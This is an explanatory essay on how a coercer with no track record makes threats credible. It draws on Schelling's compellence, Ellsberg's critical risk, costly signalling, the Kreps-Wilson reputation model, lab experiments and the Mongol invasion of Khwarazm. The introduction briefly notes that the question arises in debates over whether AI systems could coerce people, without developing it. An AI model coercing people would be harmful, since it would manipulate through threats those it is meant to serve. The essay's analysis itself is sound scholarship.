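# How a coercer with no track record makes its threats believed: reputation, compellence and collective refusal

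## Threats, promises and reputation: the basic terms

Coercion is the use of threats to change what another party does. The coercer makes the threat, and the target must decide whether to give way. The coercer loses least when the target complies without a fight, because the target believes that refusal will bring harm and that giving way will avert it. People usually base such beliefs on the past. If a coercer has punished refusals before, it has a track record, and its reputation is what targets infer from that record about its next act. A coercer with no track record has to create the same beliefs some other way, often through a demonstration, which is an act (such as punishing one target) that it carries out at some sacrifice, partly to change what others expect.

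Conquering armies have had to make their threats believed in lands that knew little about them. States with a weapon nobody had seen used have faced the same problem, as have criminal groups that lock a company's files and demand payment. It now also comes up in arguments about whether artificial intelligence systems could coerce people. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *Arms and Influence* (1966) treated war as a kind of bargaining.

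### Coercion and brute force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or holds something directly, and its success depends only on whether the other side is strong enough to prevent it. It can achieve only what needs no collaboration. Coercion makes the other side hand the thing over, so its success depends on what that side values and fears. Schelling's example was a police officer moving a prisoner. The officer can disable the man with blows, but to get him to jail without carrying him, the officer uses a grip that hurts when he resists and eases when he walks.

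The same instrument can serve either purpose. Schelling observed that a prison's success is measured by how many criminals it holds if the aim is to keep them off the streets, and by how few it has to hold if the aim is to deter people from crime.

Coercion also needs some overlap of interests. A coercer that wanted the target's suffering for its own sake would have nothing to trade. A bargain is possible only when the coercer gains more from compliance than from the target's pain, and the target loses less by complying than by suffering the pain.

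A threat works best when the coercer never has to carry it out, unlike brute force, which works by being used. Schelling's example was Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, although the threat of violence had made the Danes submit. This makes a coercer's reputation hard to judge, because one whose threats always succeed leaves no proof that it would have acted on them.

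### Why Schelling thought compellence harder than deterrence

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something. Schelling found no settled English word for a threat meant to make someone do something or give something up, so he proposed "compellence". The demands of a conqueror or an extortionist are compellent. Schelling (1966, ch. 2, "The Art of Commitment") gave several reasons why such demands are harder to make believable than deterrent threats.

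One is that the coercer has to start the action. A driver who parks across a road leaves any collision up to the other driver, but a driver who wants to clear a parked car out of his way must get going too fast to stop while the other still has time to move. In practice the compeller often has to begin the punishment and keep it going until the target acts, so it needs a punishment that it can itself bear for that long. Schelling gives an example of a well-chosen one from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended on those supplies, Washington could withhold them indefinitely, and the pressure worked. The pirate captain in the film *A High Wind in Jamaica* chooses badly when he puts a knife to the throat of the only man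 who knows where the money is, because both men know that killing him would leave the captain unable to find it out from him.

Timing is another difficulty. A threat against crossing a line can stand indefinitely, but a demand to leave needs a deadline, because without one the target can always put off complying. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply in time, and if it is too long, the target has no reason to hurry. A demand to go back is also less clear than a demand to stop, because it leaves open how far back the target must go.

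Finally, the target of a compellent threat has to yield in view of others. The Soviet Union lost no face by staying out of Western Europe, because it could always say it had never meant to invade. In 1962 it could not claim that it had been about to take its missiles out of Cuba anyway. The target of a compellent threat is therefore humiliated in addition to losing whatever it gives up, and Schelling warned that pressure can stiffen resistance for this reason. A coercer can soften the humiliation by keeping its demands private or vague, but vague demands leave the target unsure whether it has done enough.

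Biddle's *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military readers, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. That is a low rate for a tool that mostly powerful states use. It does not by itself show that deterrence works better, because nobody can count the attacks that an enemy planned and then abandoned out of fear.

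### Three things a target must judge

A target that receives a demand has to judge whether the coercer can do the harm, whether it will do the harm if the target refuses, and whether it will hold back if the target obeys. Credibility, which concerns the last two judgments, is the target's belief that the coercer will carry out a threat or keep a promise. The assurance is the promise, often unspoken, to spare a target that complies.

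A track record is most informative about capability. One success shows that the coercer has the means to carry out its threats, and that evidence applies to other targets too. Schelling noted that when General Winfield Scott's army reached Mexico City in 1847, it hardly had to explain what it could do to the city, because it had shelled the port of Vera Cruz into submission earlier in the campaign.

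Will is harder to judge from past behavior, because it depends on what the coercer has at stake each time. Schelling pointed out that nobody doubts a country will defend its own soil, but it must work to convince others that it would fight for a distant ally. A coercer that punished refusal when doing so was easy has shown little about whether it would accept heavy losses to punish again. Some coercers convince others of their will without ever having acted. Schelling's example was a bomb-maker in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks freely past the London police because he carries explosives in his pocket and they believe he would set them off. The bomb-maker remarks that the explosives alone would not protect him, and that he depends on other people's impression of his character. Schelling also thought that a reputation for being unreasonable now and then could partly substitute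 for a reputation for always following through.

A target can judge whether a coercer will stop by how it treated those who gave in before. In deterrence, this record accumulates without effort, because each day the target stays back and nothing happens confirms the coercer's promise not to strike. Compellence provides no such daily proof. "Any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances," Schelling wrote, and the compeller must promise both that it will not strike once the target has moved back a mile and that it will not then demand a second mile. He saw no good way to demonstrate this in advance except a long record of keeping one's word, which a newcomer lacks. Political scientists have since used the record of threats between states to test how much this matters.

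Harshly punishing those who refuse does not fill the gap and can widen it. If outsiders hear that a city burned but not whether its people fought or surrendered, they may conclude that the coercer burns cities even when they surrender.

### A simple rule for when a target gives in

A rough formula shows how these judgements combine. It is a simplification, useful for seeing which way things push, and nobody should expect to measure its terms in a real crisis. Let H be the harm that the coercer threatens, p the chance that the harm comes if the target refuses, q the chance that it comes even if the target complies, and v the value of what the coercer demands. Refusing costs the target p × H on average. Complying costs it v, which is gone for certain, plus q × H. Complying is the cheaper course when v + q × H is less than p × H, or in other words when

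v < (p − q) × H

Suppose H is 100, p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. The target will then accept any demand worth less than 40. Now suppose the coercer massacres the people of one town, and other towns come to see both refusal and surrender as more dangerous. If p rises to 0.9 and q to 0.6, the most the coercer can extract falls to 30, even though the other towns now fear it more.

The massacre's effect depends on how the survivors interpret it. If they are sure that the dead had refused an offer of safety, q might stay at 0.2 while p rises to 0.9, which raises the limit to 70. With p at 0.9, the massacre helps the coercer as long as q stays below 0.5.

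Proof of capability has a weaker effect than it may seem, because it raises both p, the chance that the coercer punishes refusal, and q, the chance that it attacks a target that has complied. If a target thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the coercer has the means to hurt it, and that a coercer with the means would punish refusal 75 percent of the time and attack after compliance 25 percent of the time, then p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. If the coercer now removes all doubt about its means, p rises to 0.75 and q to 0.25, and the limit rises only from 40 to 50.

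| What the target comes to believe | p | q | Largest demand it accepts (H = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 |
| The coercer certainly has the means | 0.75 | 0.25 | 50 |
| It punishes refusal and spares those who comply | 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 |
| It punishes refusal and often harms those who comply | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30 |

The formula counts the harm as equally bad whether or not the target has resisted, and it leaves out the chance that resistance succeeds. It also omits the humiliation of yielding in public, which in effect adds to v. Finally, it treats the demand as the last one, although a target that hands over its weapons or money may be easier to threaten next time.

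The defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg used the same kind of threshold in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture he gave in March 1959. In his game, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. His opening case was a grey-haired woman who passed a note to a New York bank teller. She demanded money and claimed in the note that she had acid in a glass and two men in the room. The teller could see a glass of colourless liquid but could check nothing else, and he gave her $3,420.

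Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, puts illustrative numbers on the teller's choice. He loses 0 if he refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he pays, and 100 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Paying is better once the chance of harm after refusal exceeds 20/100, or one in five, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk. In the notation above, v is 20, H is 100 and q is zero, so the critical risk is v divided by H. If the teller had also thought there was a one-in-five chance she would throw the acid after he paid, the threshold would have doubled to two in five.

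This result is encouraging for a coercer with no record. Because the demand was small compared with the harm, the teller only had to think the woman might be serious. If the demand had been worth 60 on the same scale, he would have had to think the threat was probably real.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies the same idea to nuclear war, where the fear of being hurt regardless enters directly. The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet planners would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. Above it they would strike, even if they would much rather have had no war. Ellsberg's example is placing vulnerable American missiles in Europe. The missiles would add a lot to an American first strike but little to retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them. Soviet planners would therefore have more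 reason to expect an attack, and a lower probability of one would be enough to make them strike first. The additional weapons would make deterrence less reliable, because Soviet planners would be less sure that waiting was safe.

### Cheap talk, sunk costs and tied hands

Ellsberg started from the point that threats are inherently implausible, because carrying one out usually harms the coercer and comes after the target has already refused. He listed four ways round this: the coercer can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit to lose if it backs down, leave the target unsure what would be rational for the coercer to do, or seem irrational. Later work on signalling defined the binding and the forfeit more precisely and added another kind of costly act.

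The baseline is cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. Suppose a man tells his neighbour to move a fence that stands on the man's land, or he will sue. He would say this whether or not he meant it, so the neighbour learns little. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, traces the theory to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who showed that such messages can be more precise the more closely the interests of sender and receiver align. In threats these interests align badly, because the serious coercer and the bluffer both want the target to believe them.

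Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a state's leaders to make threats more believable than talk alone. They can sink costs, which means spending something up front that they cannot recover whatever happens. Fearon's example is mobilising troops. The man with the fence sinks a cost when he pays a lawyer £400 for a formal letter. The money is gone whether or not he sues, and the letter makes suing no cheaper. The letter is evidence that he will sue to the extent that a bluffer would not have thought it worth £400. Leaders can also tie their hands, which means arranging to suffer later if they fail to follow through. Fearon had in mind audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat. The man ties his hands when he bets his brother £1,000 that he will sue by the end of the month. If the lawsuit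 would leave him £600 out of pocket, he would normally drop it. With the bet, dropping it would cost him £1,000, so the neighbour, if he knows of the bet, should expect him to sue.

In the equilibrium of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then back down when challenged. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, even though it creates a greater risk of war. In the fence example, if the neighbour has misjudged the man and refuses, the bet pushes both of them into a lawsuit that neither wants.

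Real acts rarely fit one category. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at once, because they are expensive and also change what the state can expect from fighting. The man would do both if he paid a retainer towards the case itself instead of paying for a letter. Punishing a first victim is also a mixture. The coercer spends effort and gives up whatever that victim might have paid, but unlike with a lawyer's fee, other targets also learn something about how the coercer treats people in its power, so the punishment can change q as well as p.

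Coercers can use costly signals for promises as well as threats. The man could sign an undertaking to drop every claim once the fence moves, which would expose him to a lawsuit for breach if he then asked for another metre. Someone who makes threats outside the law has no court to enforce such an undertaking, so he has to find another way to make his promise credible.

Some evidence suggests that words alone can have more effect than the theory of cheap talk allows. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) compared groups in a laboratory game in which one side either could or could not send the other a message, and recorded what the players expected. In their model, anger depends on what a person believed would happen, so making a threat can commit a person to carrying it out. They report that the results support the model. The finding concerns people who can get angry, and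 how far it extends to governments or organised gangs is an open question.

Trager cites work by Anne Sartori on how the need to keep a reputation in bargaining also lends credibility to threats, since others will be slower to believe a state they have caught bluffing. A newcomer has no such reputation to lose but may have one to gain, and game theorists have built formal models of how far that incentive alone can make its threats credible.

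## The chain-store game: how a reputation can start from a small doubt

Punishing a refusal usually harms the coercer too, and the obvious reason to do it anyway is to deter the next target, who will hear of it. Game theorists found this reasoning harder to justify than it seems. The economist Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (a 1974 working paper, published as a journal article in 1978) describes a game in which such punishment is never worthwhile.

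A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and in each town one local trader is thinking of opening a rival shop. The traders decide one after another, and everyone can see what has happened so far. A trader who stays out earns 1 from some other use of his money, and the chain earns 5 in that town. If he opens a shop, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

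Most people would expect the chain to fight the first few traders and scare off the rest. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, calculates that a chain that fights seven traders and so keeps out the next nine has already earned 45, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing the market in all 20 towns.

Selten's argument starts from the last town. The chain has no later trader to deter there, so it will share the market, and the twentieth trader will open his shop whatever the chain did before. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot keep the twentieth trader away, so the chain has no reason to start one. The nineteenth trader can work this out, and he opens as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier trader, back to the first, so every trader enters and the chain never fights. Game theorists call this backward induction.

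Selten accepted the logic but expected that even well-informed players would ignore it, and he looked for the explanation in the limits of human reasoning. He also warned against treating the story as a model of a real situation. The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, blamed the assumption that the chain's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that all the players know them, know that the others know them, and so on. Under that assumption, even if the chain has fought every previous trader, the next one still expects it not to fight, because nothing the chain does can change his belief about its payoffs.

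### A conqueror and a line of cities

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, removed that certainty by supposing that the traders give a small probability to the chain being one that would rather fight. Their game can also describe coercion if the chain is replaced by a conqueror who moves along a line of cities and demands that each submit. A city that resists is like a trader who opens a shop, and a city that submits is like one who stays out.

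The conqueror is one of two types. A weak conqueror would rather leave a defiant city alone than punish it, and a strong one would rather punish. Both types can punish, so "weak" and "strong" describe only what the conqueror prefers. Kreps and Wilson suggest that a strong type might have lower costs or might enjoy being tough. The conqueror knows its own type, but the cities have only a prior, the probability they give to its being strong before they have seen it act.

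| What happens | City | Weak conqueror | Strong conqueror |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city submits | 0 | a | a |
| The city resists and the conqueror leaves it alone | b | 0 | −1 |
| The city resists and the conqueror punishes it | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

The number b, which lies between 0 and 1, is what a city gains by defying the conqueror unpunished, as a fraction of the difference between its best and worst outcomes. A city that resists gains b if the conqueror leaves it alone and loses 1 − b if the conqueror punishes it, so it should submit when it thinks the chance of punishment is above b. For a target that doesn't fear harm after complying, b equals Ellsberg's critical risk. The number a is what the conqueror gains from one submission divided by what it loses by carrying out one punishment, and Kreps and Wilson mostly assume it is greater than 1. On this scale, Selten's payoffs give b = 1/2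 and a = 3/2.

### When a city submits

Let n be the number of cities still to decide, including the one now facing the demand. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson found, this city submits if the probability it assigns to the conqueror being strong is above b^n, and resists if that probability is below b^n. An equilibrium here is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game. Because b is less than 1, b^n shrinks as n grows, so the first cities in a long line submit even if they have only a slight suspicion that the conqueror is strong.

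The rule follows from the weak conqueror's position near the end of the line. If it always spared a city that resisted, a single punishment would prove that a conqueror was strong and every later city would submit, so a weak conqueror would do better to punish. If it always punished, a punishment would reveal nothing, the next city would be as sceptical as before, and the weak conqueror would have harmed itself for no gain. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which the weak conqueror punishes with some probability f.

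Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, fixes the value of f. If the city's belief is p, the overall chance of punishment is p + (1 − p) × f, because a strong conqueror always punishes. After a punishment, the belief that the conqueror is strong becomes

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

In equilibrium this must equal b^(n−1), the level at which the next city is indifferent between submitting and resisting. The overall chance of punishment is therefore p / b^(n−1). The current city submits if that chance is greater than b, that is, if p > b^n.

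The weak conqueror chooses at random only if punishing and sparing are equally good for it. If it spares the city, everyone learns that it is weak, all the remaining cities resist, and it gets nothing more. Punishing lowers its payoff by 1 and a submission raises it by a, so the two choices are equally good if the next city submits with probability 1/a. Earlier in the line, where p is already above b^(n−1), the weak conqueror punishes every time, because the next city will submit as long as the conqueror has never spared a city that resisted.

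### The example with a prior of one in ten

Kreps and Wilson work through the game with b = 1/2 and a prior of 1/10. The table adds the chance that the weak conqueror punishes at each stage, using a = 3/2 from Selten's payoffs.

| Cities left | b^n | Belief that the conqueror is strong | What the city does | Chance that a weak conqueror punishes resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1/32 or less | 1/10 | Submits | 1 |
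| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | Submits | 7/9 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | Resists | 1/3 |
| 2, after a punishment | 1/4 | 1/4 | Submits with probability 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, after two punishments | 1/2 | 1/2 | Submits with probability 2/3 | 0 |

If there are 20 cities, the first 17 submit. The third from last is the first to resist, because its belief that the conqueror is strong, 1/10, is below 1/8. A strong conqueror always punishes it and a weak one does so with probability 1/3, so the overall chance of punishment is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.4. That is less than b, so resisting is worth the risk. If the conqueror punishes the city, belief that it is strong rises to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4, which means it is bluffing three times out of four. If it spares the city, that belief falls to zero and the last two cities resist without harm.

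After a punishment, the next city is indifferent between submitting and resisting. If it submits, the last city learns nothing new and resists. If it resists and the conqueror punishes it too, the last city's belief that the conqueror is strong rises to 1/2. A weak conqueror always spares the last city, since there are no more cities to deter.

Because of this doubt, a weak conqueror collects from the first 17 of 20 cities and breaks even on average over the last three. In Selten's units, a chain store in the same position expects a payoff of 91 instead of 40. With ten cities left, a prior probability just above 1/1024 is enough to make the next one submit. Kreps and Wilson remark that a doubt of one in a thousand is enough whenever more than ten stages remain.

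The size of the demand matters too. With a prior of 1/10, only the last city resists if b is 0.2, as it was for Ellsberg's bank teller. If b is 0.9, because the conqueror demands nearly as much as it threatens to destroy, the last 21 cities resist.

In this equilibrium, early cities submit because they know that even a weak conqueror would punish defiance with so many cities still to come. Their submission doesn't change the conqueror's reputation, because a conqueror that nobody has defied has had no chance to show its type. The eighteenth city's belief is still 1/10 after 17 others have submitted.

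Other equilibria exist, but Kreps and Wilson argue that they are not sensible. In one, cities take a punishment as a sign of weakness, so a strong conqueror avoids punishing. If punishing can never make a conqueror look weaker, only the course of play described here remains, except when the prior falls exactly on a threshold.

### How much the result depends on the doubt

The doubt can be about how the coercer will act rather than what it wants. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had already argued that players never treat one another's future moves as certain. If the last trader thinks the chain might possibly fight, he has less to gain from entering, and the chain has a little more to gain from fighting the trader before him. This effect can grow with each earlier trader until most stay out. In Milgrom and Roberts's version,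 the coercer always loses by punishing, but the entrants think it might follow a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing.

Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that the threat can work even if every city knows the conqueror is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. Each city then submits because it expects the conqueror to punish resistance in order to intimidate the others.

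The theory's main weakness is that its results depend on which small doubt the analyst assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that an analyst could get any result he wanted by choosing the doubt cleverly, and they wrote that nothing in game theory would help him choose. The strong type in their game punishes defiance and leaves the obedient in peace. If cities feared another kind of conqueror, such as one that kills at random, they would draw different conclusions from the same acts. A coercer with no record therefore has to rely on whatever fears its targets already have about newcomers of its kind.

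### What brings demonstrations back

Conquerors and extortionists do in fact make examples of people, so something in the story must often fail to hold.

If every city is certain that the conqueror is weak, so that the prior probability of a strong conqueror is exactly zero, Selten's argument applies again, and each city resists and goes unharmed. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, even a punishment would not change any city's mind. Real witnesses to a massacre would presumably become less certain, so one shocking act might create the doubt that the mechanism needs, but the model does not include this possibility.

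A prior above zero but too small for the length of the line does produce demonstrations. With five cities, b = 1/2 and a prior of 1/100, the first city resists because 1/100 is below 1/32. A strong conqueror punishes it, and a weak one does so about 15 percent of the time. If the city is punished, the belief that the conqueror is strong rises from 1/100 to 1/16, and each later punishment at least doubles it again. With b = 1/2 and a prior above 1/128, at most seven cities have a chance of resisting, however long the line.

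Impatience has a similar effect. Kreps and Wilson consider a conqueror that values a gain from the next city less than the same gain now. If the discount is steep enough (with a = 3/2, if it values the next gain at less than 40 percent of its full value), a weak conqueror gives up at the first resistance. Cities know this, so they resist unless they think the probability that the conqueror is strong exceeds b. A single punishment then shows that the conqueror is strong, because a weak one would have given up. A conqueror known to be impatient is therefore more likely to have to punish a city to be believed, and the punishment is more convincing.

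Cities may also disagree about the conqueror. Trockel points out that both 1982 models give every entrant the same prior and the same way of revising it. Suppose the first of 20 cities is sure the conqueror is weak, while the other 19 think there is a 1/10 chance that it isn't. If the first city knows what the others think, it still submits, for the reason Milgrom gave. It resists only if it wrongly assumes the others are sure too. The conqueror, whatever its type, then punishes the city because the others are still unsure.

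Poor information can have the same result. A city that thinks it is the only target will submit only if its belief is above b, so with a prior of 1/10 it resists. The conqueror then punishes it to build a reputation with other cities, which the resisting city did not know were watching. But if news does not travel, a weak conqueror has no reason to punish, because no other city will learn of it.

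Finally, some targets would rather suffer than yield. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, entrants differ in what they have to lose, and some enter even when they are certain of a price war. The chain then has to fight early on, while the other entrants watch.

Real firms have fought such wars. Genesove and Mullin, in *Predation and its rate of return*, studied the American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated its industry from 1887 to 1914. They compared its prices with its costs and concluded that the price wars after two major episodes of entry were predatory. The company fought only when it was relatively cheap to do so, and the wars worked by strengthening its reputation as a willing predator. Their clearest effect was that new entrants and small rivals sold out to it at lower prices. This is closer to a conqueror's demand than anything in Selten's story, because the rivals gave up something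 they already had.

### Targets with reputations of their own

Kreps and Wilson also studied a single target that repeatedly faces the same coercer, when neither knows whether the other is strong or weak. A strong target prefers resisting to submitting even if punishment is certain, so in their equilibrium it never submits. A single submission therefore shows that the target is weak, just as a single failure to punish shows that the coercer is weak.

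The result is a war of attrition, a contest that hurts both sides while it lasts and gives the prize to whichever side holds out longer. In each round, a weak player gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting. It weighs the small loss from another round against the later gains it would forfeit by giving in. The longer the fight goes on, the more each side suspects that the other is strong.

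Let p be the probability the target assigns to the coercer being strong, and q the probability the coercer assigns to the target being strong. Kreps and Wilson solved a continuous-time version of the game and found that the two sides are evenly matched when q = p^c, where c = b / ((1 − b) × a). With b = 1/2 and a = 3/2, c is 2/3, so if p is 1/8, they are evenly matched when q is 1/4. If q is only 1/10, the target is at a disadvantage and gives in at once with 60 percent probability. If q is 1/2, the coercer is at a disadvantage and backs down at once with about 65 percent probability. In either case, the fight begins if the disadvantaged side doesn't yield at once.

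Kreps and Wilson stress that such a war needs two sides that both expect to meet again. If each target meets the coercer only once, and all the targets have the same unknown preferences, the first has little reason to pretend to be strong, and if it is weak it nearly always submits. A weak coercer will often fight the first few targets that resist, to stop later ones from bluffing. Milgrom and Roberts thought the two-sided model fitted the price wars that followed when Procter and Gamble took its Folger's coffee into eastern American towns where Maxwell House already sold. They suggested that the fighting may have been central to Procter and Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City.

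### How a conqueror differs from a chain store

The chain-store game models deterrence and leaves out the extra costs of the conqueror's compellence, such as keeping an army in the field until the city gives way.

The game also leaves out the problem of assurance. A city that submits gets 0 whatever the conqueror's type, so it never has to worry that the conqueror will destroy it anyway. Suppose instead that a conqueror of either type destroys one in five of the cities that submit. With b = 1/2, a city will then submit only if the chance of punishment is above 0.7. If 0.7 replaces b in the compliance rule given earlier and the prior is still 1/10, the last six cities resist instead of the last three.

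The problem is worse if strong conquerors are also crueller. If a strong conqueror would destroy more than half of the cities that submit, a city that is sure it faces one is better off resisting. Beyond some point, a stronger reputation for toughness then hurts the coercer, whereas in the original game it can only help.

Two further assumptions favour the coercer. Each city decides alone, although real targets can sometimes join forces. Punishing a city also takes the same soldiers and money each time, and the conqueror never runs short of either, however many cities it fights. But the model leaves out one advantage a real conqueror may have, which is using the money from one city to attack another.

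### What people do in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested such a model by paying volunteers to play a lending game of eight rounds. One player chose whether to lend, and a borrower chose whether to repay. Borrowers usually earned more by keeping the money, but the experimenters set a small chance that a borrower would earn more by repaying. In equilibrium, borrowers who would rather keep the money repay in the early rounds to look trustworthy, then default increasingly often towards the end.

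After many repetitions, the players behaved roughly in this way, except that borrowers repaid more often, and kept repaying for longer, than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders added a "homemade" prior, a further 17 percent chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. The game tests a reputation for keeping one's word, so it is more relevant to a coercer's assurances than to its threats.

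Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results when they used the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically in the direction opposite to the one the equilibrium implies, and homemade priors could not explain the shift. People built reputations in these games, but apparently not by the calculation that Kreps and Wilson described.

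Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store game in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. A monopolist, who could be weak or strong, faced eight different entrants in turn. Weak monopolists often fought every early entrant, even in sessions where the experimenters had planted no strong types. This suggests that players themselves supply some of the doubt about a monopolist's type. The results also contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions.

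Experiments with other designs have given less clear results. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017), who call the design of Jung and colleagues "very stylized", describe one experiment that found no predatory pricing even under very favourable conditions and another that found it when firms competed in several markets. A later team failed to reproduce the second result with the same design and succeeded only with a simpler one.

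In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested whether people invest more in their reputation when they face more entrants. Players at Princeton University took part, and each defender faced either four or eight entrants. Every defender had a one-third chance of being committed, meaning that they earned more points by fighting than by backing down. An uncommitted defender earned 300 points if an entrant stayed away, 160 for backing down and 70 for fighting. The instructions used neutral words such as "first mover", and players played the whole sequence four times.

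In equilibrium, none of the first three entrants in the eight-entrant game should challenge, because an uncommitted defender would be sure to fight them. After that, about 36 percent should challenge a defender that has never backed down, as should the same share throughout the four-entrant game. A submission is worth 140 points more to the defender than backing down, and a fight loses the defender 90 points, so an undecided entrant stays out with probability 90/140, or 64 percent, and challenges the other 36 percent of the time.

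When people played the game, however, more than 80 percent of the first entrants challenged in the four-entrant version, and the vast majority did in the eight-entrant version. Most uncommitted defenders backed down at the first challenge, and they did so more often when they faced eight entrants than when they faced four. Defenders who had not backed down deterred many of the entrants from the third onwards, but they kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant, longer than was profitable. With practice the defenders learned to fight earlier, but even in the last repetition those facing eight entrants backed down from the first about half the time.

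Taste alone does not explain the fighting, since uncommitted defenders fought just 8 percent of the time in a separate version where each defender met only one entrant. Fighting the first challenge also benefited uncommitted defenders, who earned less in that round but more in the later ones. Even so, nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several said afterwards that they had picked whichever option gave the most points in the current round.

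The most telling result for a new coercer is that the first entrants challenged almost every time, although the theory predicts that they would stay away. The entrants may have guessed that many defenders would fold, and some complained that the game was unfair to them. A real coercer with no record should probably expect a similar test. Tingley and Walter warn that undergraduates in a laboratory are very different from state leaders, and the defenders in their experiment also had to state in advance what they would do if challenged. They still suspect that some leaders, like some students, play this game badly.

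## The Mongols in Transoxiana, 1219–1220

In 1219 Genghis Khan invaded the empire of Khwarazm, where few people knew much about him. Over the following months, one town after another had to decide whether to submit. The first were in Transoxiana, the region around and between the Syr Darya and Amu Darya rivers in Central Asia. Shah Muhammad ruled Transoxiana along with parts of Iran and Afghanistan. The campaign resembles the story of the conqueror and his line of cities in the chain-store game.

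Most of the detail about individual towns comes from Juvaini's *The History of the World-Conqueror*, a Persian chronicle from about 1260. For some towns it is almost the only source.

### What the shah and his cities had heard

The shah himself had some idea of what Genghis Khan could do. The Mongols had been at war with the Jin dynasty of north China since 1211, and the shah sent an embassy there during the war. Its leader later described the journey to the chronicler Juzjani. In the version in *Report of a Mission to Yarkund in 1873*, the party marched for three days beside a hill white with the bones of people who had died in a siege, and the stench killed some of the travellers.

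The shah had also fought Mongol troops. He caught up with a force under Jochi, Genghis Khan's eldest son, as it was returning from a campaign on the steppe. The Mongols tried to avoid a battle, but he attacked. They nearly captured him, and the two sides were still fighting when night fell.

Other reports would have been more reassuring. Mongol troops had recently hunted down Küchlüg, a steppe prince who had seized the lands east of Transoxiana and persecuted the Muslims there. People in Kashghar remembered that the Mongols had asked them only for Küchlüg and had sent a herald round the town to announce that everyone could keep his own religion. The Mongols promised some hunters in the mountains of Badakhshan that they would ask for nothing more if the hunters handed Küchlüg over. They did so and went home with jewels and money. The ruler of Qayaligh, who had submitted early and won Genghis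 Khan's favour, joined the march west with his own men.

A well-informed observer could therefore have learned that the Mongols had slaughtered the people of a great city in China and had kept their word to people who gave them what they wanted. Ordinary townspeople seem to have known far less. When the Mongols prepared to storm the town of Jand, its inhabitants, most of whom had never seen a war, wondered how anyone could climb a fortress wall. According to the Foreign Exchanges newsletter *Today in Central Asian history*, hardly anyone outside the eastern steppe and north China was ready for the Mongols in 1220.

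The war grew out of a trading venture. Genghis Khan sent about 450 Muslim merchants to the shah's lands with a message proposing better relations. At Otrar, a frontier town on the Syr Darya, the governor arrested them. Juvaini writes that the governor wanted their goods and was annoyed that an Indian merchant had called him by his old, plain name. The shah approved the killing of the merchants, and only one escaped. The shah then rejected an embassy seeking reparations, which according to Encyclopaedia Iranica made an invasion inevitable. HistoryNet, a popular history site, says the shah killed envoys as well, but Juvaini does not mention this when he describes the Mongol embassies after the massacre.

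Genghis Khan arrived with a particular grievance against Otrar and the shah, which made his threat to them easy to believe. But other towns could learn little from it about what would happen to people who had done him no wrong.

### Otrar, Sighnaq and Jand

The Mongol army divided at Otrar. Genghis Khan left his sons Chagatai and Ögedei to besiege the town, sent Jochi down the Syr Darya, and marched on Bukhara himself.

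Juvaini records no offer of terms at Otrar. The governor knew he had caused the war and did not expect the Mongols to spare him, so he refused to discuss surrender. After five months his fellow commander, Qaracha, left the town at night with most of his troops. The Mongols captured and executed him and his companions, on the ground that a man who had betrayed his own master could not be loyal to them. The governor held the citadel for another month and at the end was throwing bricks from the roof. The Mongols took him alive and executed him later near Samarkand. They razed the walls, looted the town and took away the surviving craftsmen and common people to work at their trades or serve in a levy.

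Threats could not move the governor because he thought the harm would come whether he complied or not. In the rule v < (p − q) × H, p and q were therefore both close to 1, and even a trivial demand was too much to accept. Qaracha's death showed other officers that surrender was not safe for them either.

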